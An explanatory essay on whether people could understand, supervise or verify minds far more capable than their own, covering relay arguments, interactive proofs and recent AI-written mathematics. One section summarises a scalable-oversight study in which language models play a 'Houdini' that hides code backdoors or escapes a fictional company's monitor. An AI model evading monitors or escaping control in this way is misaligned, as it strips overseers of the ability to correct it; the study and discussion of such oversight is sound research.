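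Joe Carlsmith, who also estimated the brain's computing power, gives a version of the argument in *How might we solve the alignment problem*. He wants to know whether people could use AI systems they trust to control a more intelligent one that they don't. The weaker systems would have to match the quality of the stronger one's work, perhaps by running as many copies, taking longer or debating the question among themselves. This plan could fail if an AI of "IQ 1000" could do something that no number of AIs of IQ 999 could do, however long they had. (An IQ of 1000 would be 60 standard deviations above the average, so the figure is only a label for a place far up the chain.)

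Carlsmith considers an argument against such barriers. Suppose that enough agents of IQ 100, with enough time, can do anything that an agent of IQ 101 can do, that enough agents of IQ 101 can do anything that an agent of IQ 102 can do, and so on. Then enough agents of IQ 100 can do anything that an agent of IQ 1000 can do. To deny this, you have to say that at some level a tiny gain in intelligence makes a task possible that no number of slightly less intelligent agents could ever manage, and Carlsmith asks whether so small a gain can really make that much of a difference.

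Carlsmith himself sees a problem with this, since it seems to imply that enough mice, given enough time, could invent general relativity. He rules out arranging the mice into a giant computer that runs a superintelligence, or letting them scurry about until they hit on the theory by accident. Without these cheats, the mice would presumably fail. But small steps led from mouse-like mammals to Einstein, so at least one of those steps must have made a difference that greater numbers could not make up for.

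A defender could say that language was the decisive step and that there are no others above it. That may be true, but it is Hanson's and Deutsch's claim about universality, which would make the relay argument unnecessary. Without that claim, the small size of the steps doesn't rule out another decisive step above us.

### Children and a barbell

The argument also has a logical gap. A commenter on Carlsmith's post points out that enough four-year-olds can lift any weight that a five-year-old can, enough five-year-olds can lift any weight that a six-year-old can, and so on up to the world record. But no crowd of four-year-olds could lift a record-breaking barbell, because there isn't room for them all to grip it.

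Suppose that six people fit round the bar, that a four-year-old can lift 10 kg, and that each year of age adds 20 per cent. Six four-year-olds can lift 60 kg, far more than the 12 kg a five-year-old can lift. At every later age, six children can likewise outlift one child a year older. Although each of these steps is true, no number of four-year-olds can outlift a fourteen-year-old, who can lift about 62 kg, because only six fit round the bar.

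Another commenter explains what went wrong. Each step compares a team at one level with a *single* agent at the next. Let S(*n*) be the tasks that one agent of IQ *n* can do, and T(*n*) the tasks that some number of them can do together. Carlsmith's steps have the form

S(*n* + 1) ⊆ T(*n*)

which means that every task in the first set is also in the second. When we replace the agent of IQ 102 with a team of IQ 101, we next need agents of IQ 100 who can do whatever that whole *team* can do. The steps would have to be

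T(*n* + 1) ⊆ T(*n*)

This repair makes the argument valid, but the new premise is harder to believe. It is false of the children, since six five-year-olds can lift 72 kg and four-year-olds can never lift more than 60 kg.

We could try to get the stronger premise from the weaker one by replacing every member of the team with a team. This works if the job divides into parts that each member does alone. But if each agent needs two replacements, the team doubles at every step, and after 266 of the 900 steps it has more members than there are atoms in the observable universe. Carlsmith mentions a milder form of this problem. People might be able to evaluate something in principle but lack the evaluators or time to do it, although AI systems are easier to copy and speed up.

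Some thinking may be impossible to divide up. The commenter who thought of the barbell argues that a person can notice a connection between two parts of a problem only by having both in mind at once. Suppose a theory contains 100 ideas and nobody can hold more than ten in mind. There are 4,950 pairs of ideas, so 4,950 people could examine one pair each. But if the crucial insight depends on seeing eleven ideas together, and they can't be grouped into fewer, nobody will have it, however many people work on the theory. The other commenter replies that AI systems can probably coordinate more easily than people. That would help them share what they have noticed, but it wouldn't help with something that none of them can notice.

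### How a small difference can decide

In another reply under Carlsmith's post, a commenter says that nobody can learn a subject that requires more information than their memory can store. The commenter thinks this is the only hard barrier, and that otherwise more intelligent people just learn faster.

But a difference in speed can become a barrier. The commenter quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who thinks that scientific ability falls off gradually and that other people would have discovered general relativity after Einstein. Shulman adds that at some levels people can't learn a field because they forget its skills faster than they acquire them. Suppose you learn ten facts a day and forget 1 per cent of what you know. Once you know 1,000 facts, you forget ten a day, so your total stops growing. Someone who learns twelve facts a day can reach almost 1,200. If a subject requires knowing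 1,100 facts at once, this person will master it in about eight months and you never will, even though your memory has no fixed limit and you learn only a little more slowly.

Notebooks would help, unless you have to hold all the facts in your head at once. Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested to Carlsmith that even with notebooks there might be a threshold of reliability below which errors accumulate faster than the thinker can find and remove them.

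Such a threshold would be sharp. Suppose that correcting an error introduces *r* new ones on average. If *r* is less than 1, fully removing one original error takes an average of 1/(1 − *r*) corrections, which is 10 if *r* is 0.9 and 100 if *r* is 0.99. If *r* is 1.01, the number of errors tends to grow with every round of corrections. Reducing *r* from 1.01 to 0.99 is therefore enough to turn a mind that usually can't finish a long piece of reasoning into one that can. A mind just past the threshold is still extremely slow, as Cotton-Barratt expected.

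So epsilon *can* make that much of a difference. This doesn't show that such a threshold exists above the human level. People with notebooks, colleagues and computers may already be past this one, since mathematicians complete proofs hundreds of pages long.

### Explaining through intermediaries

A team can finish a job that none of its members understands, so even a sound argument about tasks would not establish understanding. In another kind of relay, the mind at the top explains its thoughts to the one just below it, which explains them to the next, and so on down to us.

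People already depend on go-betweens. *Interfaces as a Scarce Resource* describes lawyers, accountants, lobbyists and programmers as interfaces to complicated systems, and infers from their earnings that good interfaces are scarce. A software engineer, for instance, translates what a client wants into a language computers can process. The client gets a working program, usually without learning any more about programming, which is often the reason for hiring an engineer.

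An explanation can also lose something each time someone simplifies it. A physicist tells a student that air scatters light in proportion to the fourth power of its frequency, so it scatters blue light about four times as strongly as red. The student tells a younger brother that air scatters blue light more, and the brother tells a small child that air bounces blue light around. Everyone has told the truth, and the child has learned something about why the sky is blue, but could never work out from this version how much more strongly air scatters blue light than red.

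If each relay keeps 95 per cent of the explanation it receives, about 49 per cent is left after 14 relays (0.95¹⁴) and about 0.6 per cent after 100. To deliver half of the explanation through 900 relays, each one would have to lose less than 0.08 per cent.

A steady loss isn't inevitable, however. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes has passed through roughly ninety generations of teachers and pupils, and we still have all of it because each reader can check it and fill any gaps. Intermediaries could also pass on an explanation intact if the minds below them could check what they heard.

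The more serious difficulty is at the bottom of the chain, where the last explanation has to fit into a human mind. In the example with a reach of 1.5, the first mind above us understands the 41st, but we do not. If it could pass on everything it understood about the 41st mind, we would understand that mind too, which contradicts the assumption that we don't. The same problem arises for Davidson's Saturnian, who could only tell us what a Plutonian had said if our language could express it.

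Intermediaries can therefore help us when we lack the steps leading up to an idea, as a good school helps a child who has never heard of fractions. They can't give us an idea too large or too strange for a human brain to hold. Deutsch and McGinn already disagreed about whether such ideas exist, and adding intermediaries doesn't settle their dispute.

We might not need intermediaries for teaching, since the mind at the top may teach better than any of the minds below it and could talk to us directly. Trust is a better reason to use them, because we may be able to check the honesty of a mind slightly above us much more easily than that of a mind far above us.

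### A chain of supervisors

AI researchers have studied chains of this kind as a way of controlling machines. They call it scalable oversight when weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimate how often it would work. They treat supervision as a contest between a "Guard" and a usually stronger "Houdini" that tries to get past it, and they had language models play both roles in four games:

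- *Mafia*: one player secretly eliminates the others, who try to identify the culprit and vote them out.
- *Debate*: two models argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and a judge, who is the Guard, picks the right one.
- *Backdoor Code*: Houdini hides a flaw in a working program, and the Guard inspects the program.
- *Wargames*: Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, the Guard plays its monitor, and a third model decides what happens.

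Engels and colleagues gave each model one Elo rating for playing Guard and another for playing Houdini, and compared these with its general rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. In Debate and Wargames, models with higher general ratings were better Guards but hardly better Houdinis. In Backdoor Code, Houdinis gained more from general ability than Guards did. Stronger Houdinis were no better at hiding a flaw, but they were more likely to produce one that worked.

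The researchers then calculated how likely a chain of supervision is to succeed. In the chain, a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted supervisor of the next if the supervision works. Every step has to succeed, so they multiplied the chances of success at each step. Smaller steps make each contest easier for the Guard, but they also add contests that it could lose.

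To see how this works, suppose the chain has to cover a gap of 400 points, and each extra point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating in both roles. Their formula then gives these chances that the whole chain succeeds:

| Number of steps | Game that favours an equal Guard by 800 points | Game that favours neither side |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 9% |
| 2 | 94% | 6% |
| 10 | 88% | 0.03% |

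Dividing the gap into smaller steps helps a little in the first game and hurts in the second. Even in the first game, the Guard loses about one contest in 101 to a Houdini of equal general ability, so a chain of ever smaller steps would eventually fail. Engels and colleagues prove that in games strongly favouring the Guard, the best number of steps approaches the gap multiplied by ln 10 and divided by 400, or about 2.3 for a gap of 400 points.

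For their own four games, they estimate that supervision across a gap of 400 points, using the best number of steps, would succeed 51.7 per cent of the time in Debate, 13.5 per cent in Mafia, 10.0 per cent in Backdoor Code and 9.4 per cent in Wargames. The rates fall further as the gap grows. The Debate figure is close to chance, since a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time.

These are rough estimates. Engels and colleagues ran single contests, never a whole chain, and they acknowledge that a mistake at one step might make later mistakes more or less likely. They had to instruct the models to behave deceptively, and the models they used, such as GPT-4o, are now old. But whichever models are used, the chance that a whole chain of supervisors succeeds is the product of the chances of success at each step, so each step needs to be very reliable.

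Even a reliable chain would not give anyone at the bottom an understanding of the mind at the top. In Backdoor Code, the Guard can win by flagging a program as suspicious without working out what the hidden flaw does. Carlsmith similarly suggests that a large team of IQ 999 might be able to evaluate the work of an AI of IQ 1000 even if the team couldn't produce that work. For example, multiplying 83 by 97 to get 8,051 is easier than finding those two prime factors, but it doesn't show how someone found them.

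If the chain works, each mind has a reason to trust the next, and people at the bottom have a reason to trust the last mind. But they may have no idea what that mind is thinking, even if they know it passed every test.

### A horizon that moves

People might also climb the chain themselves, as Moravec intended to. In one of the *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998), Michael Lorrey argued that the singularity is a horizon, which moves as the observer does. He reasoned that if we become more intelligent as we approach it, we will also see further ahead, and he concluded that nobody will ever reach it.

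The example with a reach of 1.5 works exactly this way. A person who climbed ten steps could understand the 50th mind but not the 51st. However far they climbed, the first mind they couldn't understand would still be 41 steps ahead. Lorrey's horizon thus moves incomprehensible minds further away without eliminating them.

He also claimed that our internet civilisation must already be "superhumanly incomprehensible" to some people alive today. This is a poor example because those people could learn to use the internet, which puts them in Mark Twain's position rather than the goldfish's.

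Alexander Chislenko made a similar suggestion in *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*. He preferred the phrase "Concept Horizon" to "singularity" because a horizon implies an observer, can be approached from many places and always stays out of reach. He thought most people had already reached the point where they could no longer make sense of technological society.

Vinge answered Lorrey three days later. He agreed that a person who became greater than human would see a horizon, but he gave two reasons for keeping his own word. One was his familiar comparison with the goldfish. The other was that "horizon" suggests the same person is there throughout. Vinge compared the change to a four-cell embryo becoming a child. That change is so large that talk of a moving horizon seems out of place, even though the child certainly "encompasses" the embryo and you could say the embryo has merely been enhanced.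 He found it hard to see the process as "one of 'us' just moving along to better things".

### Whether the climber is still the same person

Chislenko also took this worry seriously. In his comments he wrote that changing something beyond recognition looks much like destroying it, even if every change is an improvement, and he called this "death forward". His remedy was to give up the idea of a fixed identity and think of yourself as a process.

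Bostrom was more relaxed about who the later minds would be. In the same collection he remarked that the posthumans who govern the future "might even be us". He later argued in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008) that a person could survive even a very large enhancement under the right conditions, just as children survive growing up. The changes should be gradual and freely chosen, for instance, and the person should keep their old abilities, their memories and many of their relationships.

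The philosopher Nicholas Agar is less confident. In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014) he accepts moderate improvements but opposes radical ones, which would take people far beyond the present human range. He thinks changes this large would be more disruptive than growing up. A radically enhanced person might have so little interest in their earlier life that their memories would no longer connect them to it.

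Both could be right about different parts of the same chain. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid imagined a boy who is flogged for robbing an orchard, becomes a young officer and ends up as an old general. The officer remembers the flogging, and the general remembers being the officer but has forgotten the flogging, so remembering is not transitive. Being the same person is transitive, so if the boy is the officer and the officer is the general, then the boy is the general, even though the general has forgotten the flogging.

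Bostrom's gradual steps could keep each stage closely connected to the next, as the officer is to the general. Agar's worry is about the first and last stages. Philosophers who think identity requires only an unbroken series of overlapping memories will say that the person survives. Those who think it requires some direct connection between the first and last stages can't conclude this just because each stage is connected to the next, since later stages may have no direct connection to the first. Vinge's embryo is a harder case for a memory-based theory because it has no memories to pass on, though most people would still say that each of us was once an embryo.

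### Who "we" would be

If Bostrom is right and the person at the top of the chain is one of us, then "we" could understand even the thousandth mind, but only in the sense that an embryo can understand calculus because it may grow into someone who can.

Lorrey expected the meaning of "human" to shift as well, because observers at every level would apply the word to themselves. Two people far apart on the chain could then both say "no human can understand this" and mean different limits. The claim is useful only if the speaker specifies whose limit they mean.

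Some people would probably not move up the chain. One contributor to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* expected that most of humanity would take no part in the change and would barely notice it. For those who stayed behind, the people who had moved up would be among the minds they were trying to understand. Someone who had moved up would be an unusually good intermediary because they would remember being confused in the same way, but they could explain only what a human mind can grasp.

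## What can be known about a mind we do not fully understand

People who can't follow a mind's thoughts, even with help from intermediaries, may still be able to predict some of what it does. Several of Vinge's critics made this point in 1998. Finney (1998), a cryptographer, argued that insects deal with people rather well, so even if a superhuman mind is to us as we are to an insect, it doesn't follow that we can know nothing useful about it. A butterfly has evolved a rough model of the world, with which it finds flowers, rests when it needs to and avoids large animals, including people who might want to catch it. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have prospered alongside us for a very long time.

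Finney claims that insects have a model of us that is accurate at the level of detail they need, though he doubts that they understand anything at all. He claims that we might likewise draw simple but correct conclusions about minds whose thoughts are far beyond our understanding.

Natural selection shaped insects' responses to larger animals over thousands of generations, as individuals that misjudged those animals died, whereas we would be meeting a new kind of mind for the first time. The insects that thrive around people are also a biased sample, since other species vanished when people drained their marshes or ploughed their meadows. Even a successful model of human behaviour fails once people study and exploit it, as they do with poisoned bait that a cockroach takes for food. Simple predictions about a superior mind are therefore most reliable when it takes no interest in us.

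### Predicting from goals

In the same debate, Bostrom hoped we could predict a good deal about a superintelligence from its goals, just as we can predict that a strong chess engine will win. He expected a superintelligence to colonise space in a sphere growing at a large fraction of the speed of light. If many independent agents competed, he thought we could use economics to predict some of their behaviour.

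He also pointed out that people will create these minds and so can influence what they value. In his "track hypothesis", each value the builders might plausibly choose puts the world on a track towards the state that contains the most of that value. He thought a superintelligence whose only purpose was to turn the universe into park benches was implausible only because nobody would have a reason to build it.

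We could predict the benches without understanding the engineering, but only because we have the concept of a bench. Bostrom admits that other cases are harder. If the goal were pleasure, we might be unable to work out which arrangement of matter contains the most of it, or to imagine what such pleasure would feel like. He allows that we could be as unable to imagine posthuman experience as goldfish are to imagine ours, and still be able to predict posthumans in many respects.

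If a goal involves a concept we lack, we can't know what the goal is. A dog can learn that its owner wants it to sit, but not that she wants to finish her tax return. It can still learn that she will stay at her desk and won't like being interrupted. Similarly, we might have no idea what a superior mind ultimately wants but still expect it to gather energy and materials and avoid being destroyed, since these help with almost any goal. Bostrom developed this idea in his later work.

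Predictions like these depend on the mind having a use for more resources. A mind that only wanted to answer one question might answer it and stop, without creating an expanding sphere. Astronomers have not seen such a sphere, but that may just mean that nobody near enough has built a superintelligence.

Knowing a mind's goal can also become less useful for predicting its behavior as the mind learns more. Suppose engineers build a machine to make people happy, and it discovers that the word "happy" covers several different brain states, which often conflict. We could no longer say what the machine would do, although nobody had changed its goal. Bostrom argued that a superintelligence would not change its most fundamental values, but it would still have to decide what those values mean under its new concepts. His prediction also assumes that the builders give the machine the values they intended,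 and he accepted that a serious mistake could prevent this.

### Limits that apply to every mind

The physicist Michael Nielsen, another of the 1998 commentators, thought it ridiculous to say that we can predict nothing about a world run by superior machines. Prediction doesn't require certainty. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but people had good reason to think it very likely. Nielsen suggested that we can make progress by ruling things out.

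Special relativity implies that anyone who could send a signal faster than light could also send one into the past. There is no evidence that anyone can signal into the past, and there are good theoretical reasons to think it's impossible, so we can be fairly confident that no superintelligence will do either. In 1982 physicists proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, and their proof used only facts known since the 1920s. We may therefore already know enough to discover further limits on minds far above ours.

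Nielsen also gives an example from computer science, a problem called Succinct Circuit Value. Each logic gate in a circuit combines its inputs into a 0 or a 1, and you can find the circuit's output by working through the gates in order. But a short program can describe an enormous circuit by stating, for any gate number, what that gate does and which gates feed into it. If the gate numbers have 100 binary digits, the circuit can have about 10³⁰ gates.

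Mathematicians have proved that no ordinary computer can solve this problem efficiently in every case. Computer scientists believe the same is true of quantum computers but have not proved it, so Nielsen goes too far when he states it as fact.

Physical limits on a superior mind are less certain than mathematical ones, because they depend on our theories of physics, which such a mind might correct. But most of what people hope or fear a superintelligence will do is well within both kinds of limit, so knowing the limits doesn't help us choose safeguards.

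### Checking a claim without understanding it

If a superior mind tells us something, we may be able to check that it is true without understanding how the mind knows. For example, if it gives us two factors of a number, we can check them by multiplying. In the 1980s computer scientists found that asking random questions lets us check many claims for which we have no such short calculation.

One of their examples is about graphs, which are dots joined by lines. Two graphs have the same structure if you can match up their dots so that the lines match too. Four dots joined in a row have a different structure from one dot joined to three others, although both graphs have four dots and three lines. With 50 dots in each graph, there are about 3 × 10⁶⁴ ways to match them up, so nobody could try them all.

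Suppose a machine claims that two large graphs, A and B, differ in structure. In 1986 Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson described a way to test such a claim:

1. Toss a coin in secret to choose A or B.
2. Redraw the chosen graph with its dots renamed in a random order.
3. Show the machine the new drawing and ask which graph it came from.

If the graphs differ, a powerful enough machine can always answer correctly. If they have the same structure, the new drawing is equally likely to have come from either, so the machine can only guess, however intelligent it is. A cheating machine is therefore right half the time. It passes 10 rounds about once in a thousand attempts and 20 rounds about once in a million (1/2²⁰).

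You learn that the graphs differ but nothing about how they differ. The test works even if the machine is dishonest, but it requires a secret coin toss, because a machine that could predict your choices would pass every time. People are bad at choosing at random, so it would be unwise to choose in your head.

### How far such checks extend

This way of checking covers far more than graphs. Computer scientists call the class of yes-or-no questions that allow it IP, for "interactive proof". The checker has only a modest amount of time, while the machine answering the questions may have unlimited power. In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that IP is the same as PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a modest amount of memory, even if it takes an astronomical amount of time. ("Modest" means that the amount grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.)

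In Hex, two players try to connect opposite sides of a board, which can be any size. A powerful enough machine could convince you that White can force a win from a given position, even if you could never follow the winning strategy.

The main idea behind the proof is to turn a logical question into a very long sum, and then use random numbers to check the sum without adding it up. For a small example, take the formula

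*g*(*x*, *y*) = 3*x* + 2*xy* + *y*

and suppose the machine claims that its four values, with *x* and *y* each equal to 0 or 1, add up to 10. The checker asks for the total with *x* left open, *s*(*x*) = *g*(*x*, 0) + *g*(*x*, 1). An honest machine answers 8*x* + 1. The checker confirms that *s*(0) + *s*(1) = 1 + 9 = 10, and then picks a random value for *x*, say 5. The machine's formula gives *s*(5) = 41, and the checker's own calculation agrees, since *g*(5, 0) + *g*(5, 1) = 15 + 26 = 41.

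A machine that falsely claimed a total of 12 would need a formula to match, such as 8*x* + 2. At *x* = 5 this gives 42, which exposes the lie. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so if the checker picks *x* at random from a million numbers, the chance of missing the lie is at most one in a million.

With 300 variables instead of two, the sum would have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ terms, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The checker can handle one variable per round and, after 300 rounds, finish by calculating a single value of *g*. If *g* is as simple in each variable as it is here, the checker accepts a false claim at most 0.03 per cent of the time.

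The result applies only to questions stated in formal terms. Nobody can yet state "Would this policy make people's lives better?" as a question about a Hex board or a sum. Even when we have a formal question, someone has to check that it is the question we meant to ask. A machine could also mislead us by choosing which true claims to prove.

### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

AI systems that surpass people in one field offer some evidence about how much we could learn from a superior mind. AlphaZero mastered chess by playing against itself, without human supervision, so it could have developed ideas that no person had. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted concepts from the program's internal workings and tried to teach them to four top grandmasters.

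The players first tried to solve chess positions that illustrated the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new positions of the same kind. All four improved. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may encode knowledge about chess that people don't have, but that this knowledge is "ultimately not beyond human grasp".

Four players are a small sample, and some of their improvement may have come from practice. The researchers had also kept only the concepts they could teach to another program, so the grandmasters may never have seen the ones that were harder to teach. And a player who finds AlphaZero's move has learned something useful but may play it for a different reason. The experiment shows that people can learn some of what a superhuman player knows, but not whether they could learn all of it.

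### Mathematics that people can check but not yet follow

Mathematics is a better test than chess because its problems are not confined to a fixed board. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 families of problems, most of them written by an unreleased AI model. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, reports that the model attempted about 4,000 problems and that about half the manuscripts were unverified at release.

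OpenAI supplied many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean version in late November.

The others are less certain. Within a day of release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A wrong sign invalidated an argument in one of them, and two more relied on the same construction. OpenAI revised another 14. Liu says that a checking program called OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 manuscripts it examined, though OSVerify is his own group's tool. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will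 contain errors, possibly serious ones.

Few people have had time to read much of the collection. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, found seven relevant and saw that only one had a formal check. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin".

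This sounds more like a complaint about bad writing than an encounter with an alien concept. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) supports that impression. Xie used AI to search 38 of the families for new lemmas and methods. Many of the proofs applied established methods in new settings, and none contained a theory as fundamental as the great ones of the last century. Xie also reports using a lemma from a manuscript on three-layer logic circuits to prove a similar result for circuits of any fixed depth greater than two. So people may already be able to reuse some of these ideas, although Xie did not verify the original proofs and has not yet published his own.

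AI proofs may still differ from ours in systematic ways. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compares them with the proofs in Euclid's *Elements* by which earlier results each proof depends on. The AI was more likely to take a different route when the proposition needed a more complex proof. If that pattern extends to research mathematics, the hardest results may have the least familiar proofs. But an unfamiliar proof isn't necessarily incomprehensible, and anyone who can follow Euclid could presumably follow the AI's alternatives.

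### Trusting one proof and reading another

In September OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and published it as a written paper and as Lean code. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compares them and finds that some claims in the written paper are stronger than what the Lean code proves, so the code doesn't guarantee that the written proof is correct.

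Anders Hansen, who led the study, thinks the code does contain a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs. If so, the computer has verified a different proof from the one mathematicians have been studying.

In October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. OpenAI asked five physicists to assess it. They compared the Lean code, about a million lines long, with the original problem and said on 10 November that they were satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the physicists said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof.

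Ten days later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code. Independent mathematicians checked it with several programs and found every step valid, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

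Someone still had to confirm that the statement at the top of the code is the Riemann hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported a few days later that nobody outside the team was known to have done so. Checking this should be much less work than reading the proof, since it involves only the statement and the definitions it uses.

Alpöge admits that he does not fully understand the proof either. He warned that his summary of the parts Claude had worked out "might make zero sense". A person reading one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would need about 16 years to read all the code, and could finish without grasping the main idea. The number theorist Frank Calegari wrote that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things".

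So far, these proofs are beyond human understanding only in practice. Alpöge says that his code is "full of garbage" and expects most of the argument to become unnecessary once someone finds a simpler route. Earlier, in May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Liu reports that nine mathematicians then verified and explained the argument.

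Nobody has reported a concept from any of these proofs that experts could not learn after years of study, but the proofs are only months old.

### From one field to a general mind

Even if people eventually understand every one of these proofs, they might not understand a mind that surpassed them at everything. The models learned mathematics largely from human writing, so we should expect their concepts to resemble ours. AlphaZero's concepts didn't come from human games, but it plays a human game with a few simple rules. A mind with its own way of thinking about people, politics or its experience could be much harder to learn from.

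Hindustan Times points out that medicine and materials science have nothing like Lean, which checks mathematical proofs, so no software can certify a treatment that nobody can explain. A clinical trial could show that the treatment works even if nobody understands why, but trials are slow and can miss harms that appear only after many years.

Understanding AI raises the opposite possibility, that the ability to solve the hardest mathematical problems does not carry over to tasks such as planning a wedding. If so, the systems that wrote these proofs are not general minds far above ours, and we can learn little about such minds from whether we can follow the proofs.

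### Planning for minds we cannot follow

Bostrom had a practical reason for resisting the claim that the future after superintelligence is unpredictable. If we could know nothing about that future, we could not anticipate where our present actions would lead, and we would have no reason to try to make it go well.

That would be bad news, but it isn't evidence against the claim. Bostrom's point works better as advice about how to act when we aren't sure. Let *p* be the chance that the future is at least partly predictable, and let *d* be how much better a careful plan would do than a careless one in that case. If the future is totally unpredictable, we have no reason to expect either plan to do better, so the expected difference is zero. Overall, the careful plan has an expected advantage of

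*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *pd*

Someone who is 90 per cent sure that the future is totally unpredictable still has a reason to plan, though only a tenth as strong as it would otherwise be. The claim that careful plans usually backfire in unforeseen ways is itself a prediction, so a critic who makes it is no longer claiming that the future is totally unpredictable.

Carlsmith considers how we should think about what far greater minds might discover. He imagines that people scan human brains into computers and enlarge them until each mind fills a 50-floor building. Ten million of these minds then work together for 1,000 years to understand everything that people have ever tried to understand. We should clearly defer to them on many subjects, and he distinguishes two ways of doing so:

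- *Concrete deference* assumes that they can answer our questions. They know what a higher minimum wage does to unemployment, for instance, and which theory of ethics is true.
- *Sublime deference* assumes that they think in ways we can't about subjects we can't conceive of, so that they stand to us more as Einstein does to a mouse than as Einstein does to Newton.

Carlsmith thinks we should defer in both ways. Many of our concepts are good enough to last. We know far more about rocks than people did in the Stone Age, but we still use the concept of a rock. Other concepts will probably disappear. People in 1500 might have expected us to know the best techniques of exorcism by now. Carlsmith suspects that future minds will similarly drop some of our philosophical questions or ask something quite different.

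The distinction matters to anyone who wants to leave instructions for such minds. Suppose a man in 1500 had left money to train the best exorcists. If trustees today had to follow his words exactly, they would waste the money. If he had explained that he wanted to help people with fits and terrors, they could spend it on epilepsy drugs, which he could never have imagined. In such cases, English courts can redirect a charity's money to a purpose close to the original one, under a rule known as cy-près.

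The founder of a medical trust doesn't need to understand modern medicine for the trustees to carry out his wishes, as long as they understand what he wanted. Minds far above ours might likewise understand our wishes, even if we could never understand why they carried them out as they did. But trustees who understand a founder perfectly can still spend his money on themselves, and courts can stop them only because judges can follow what they have done.
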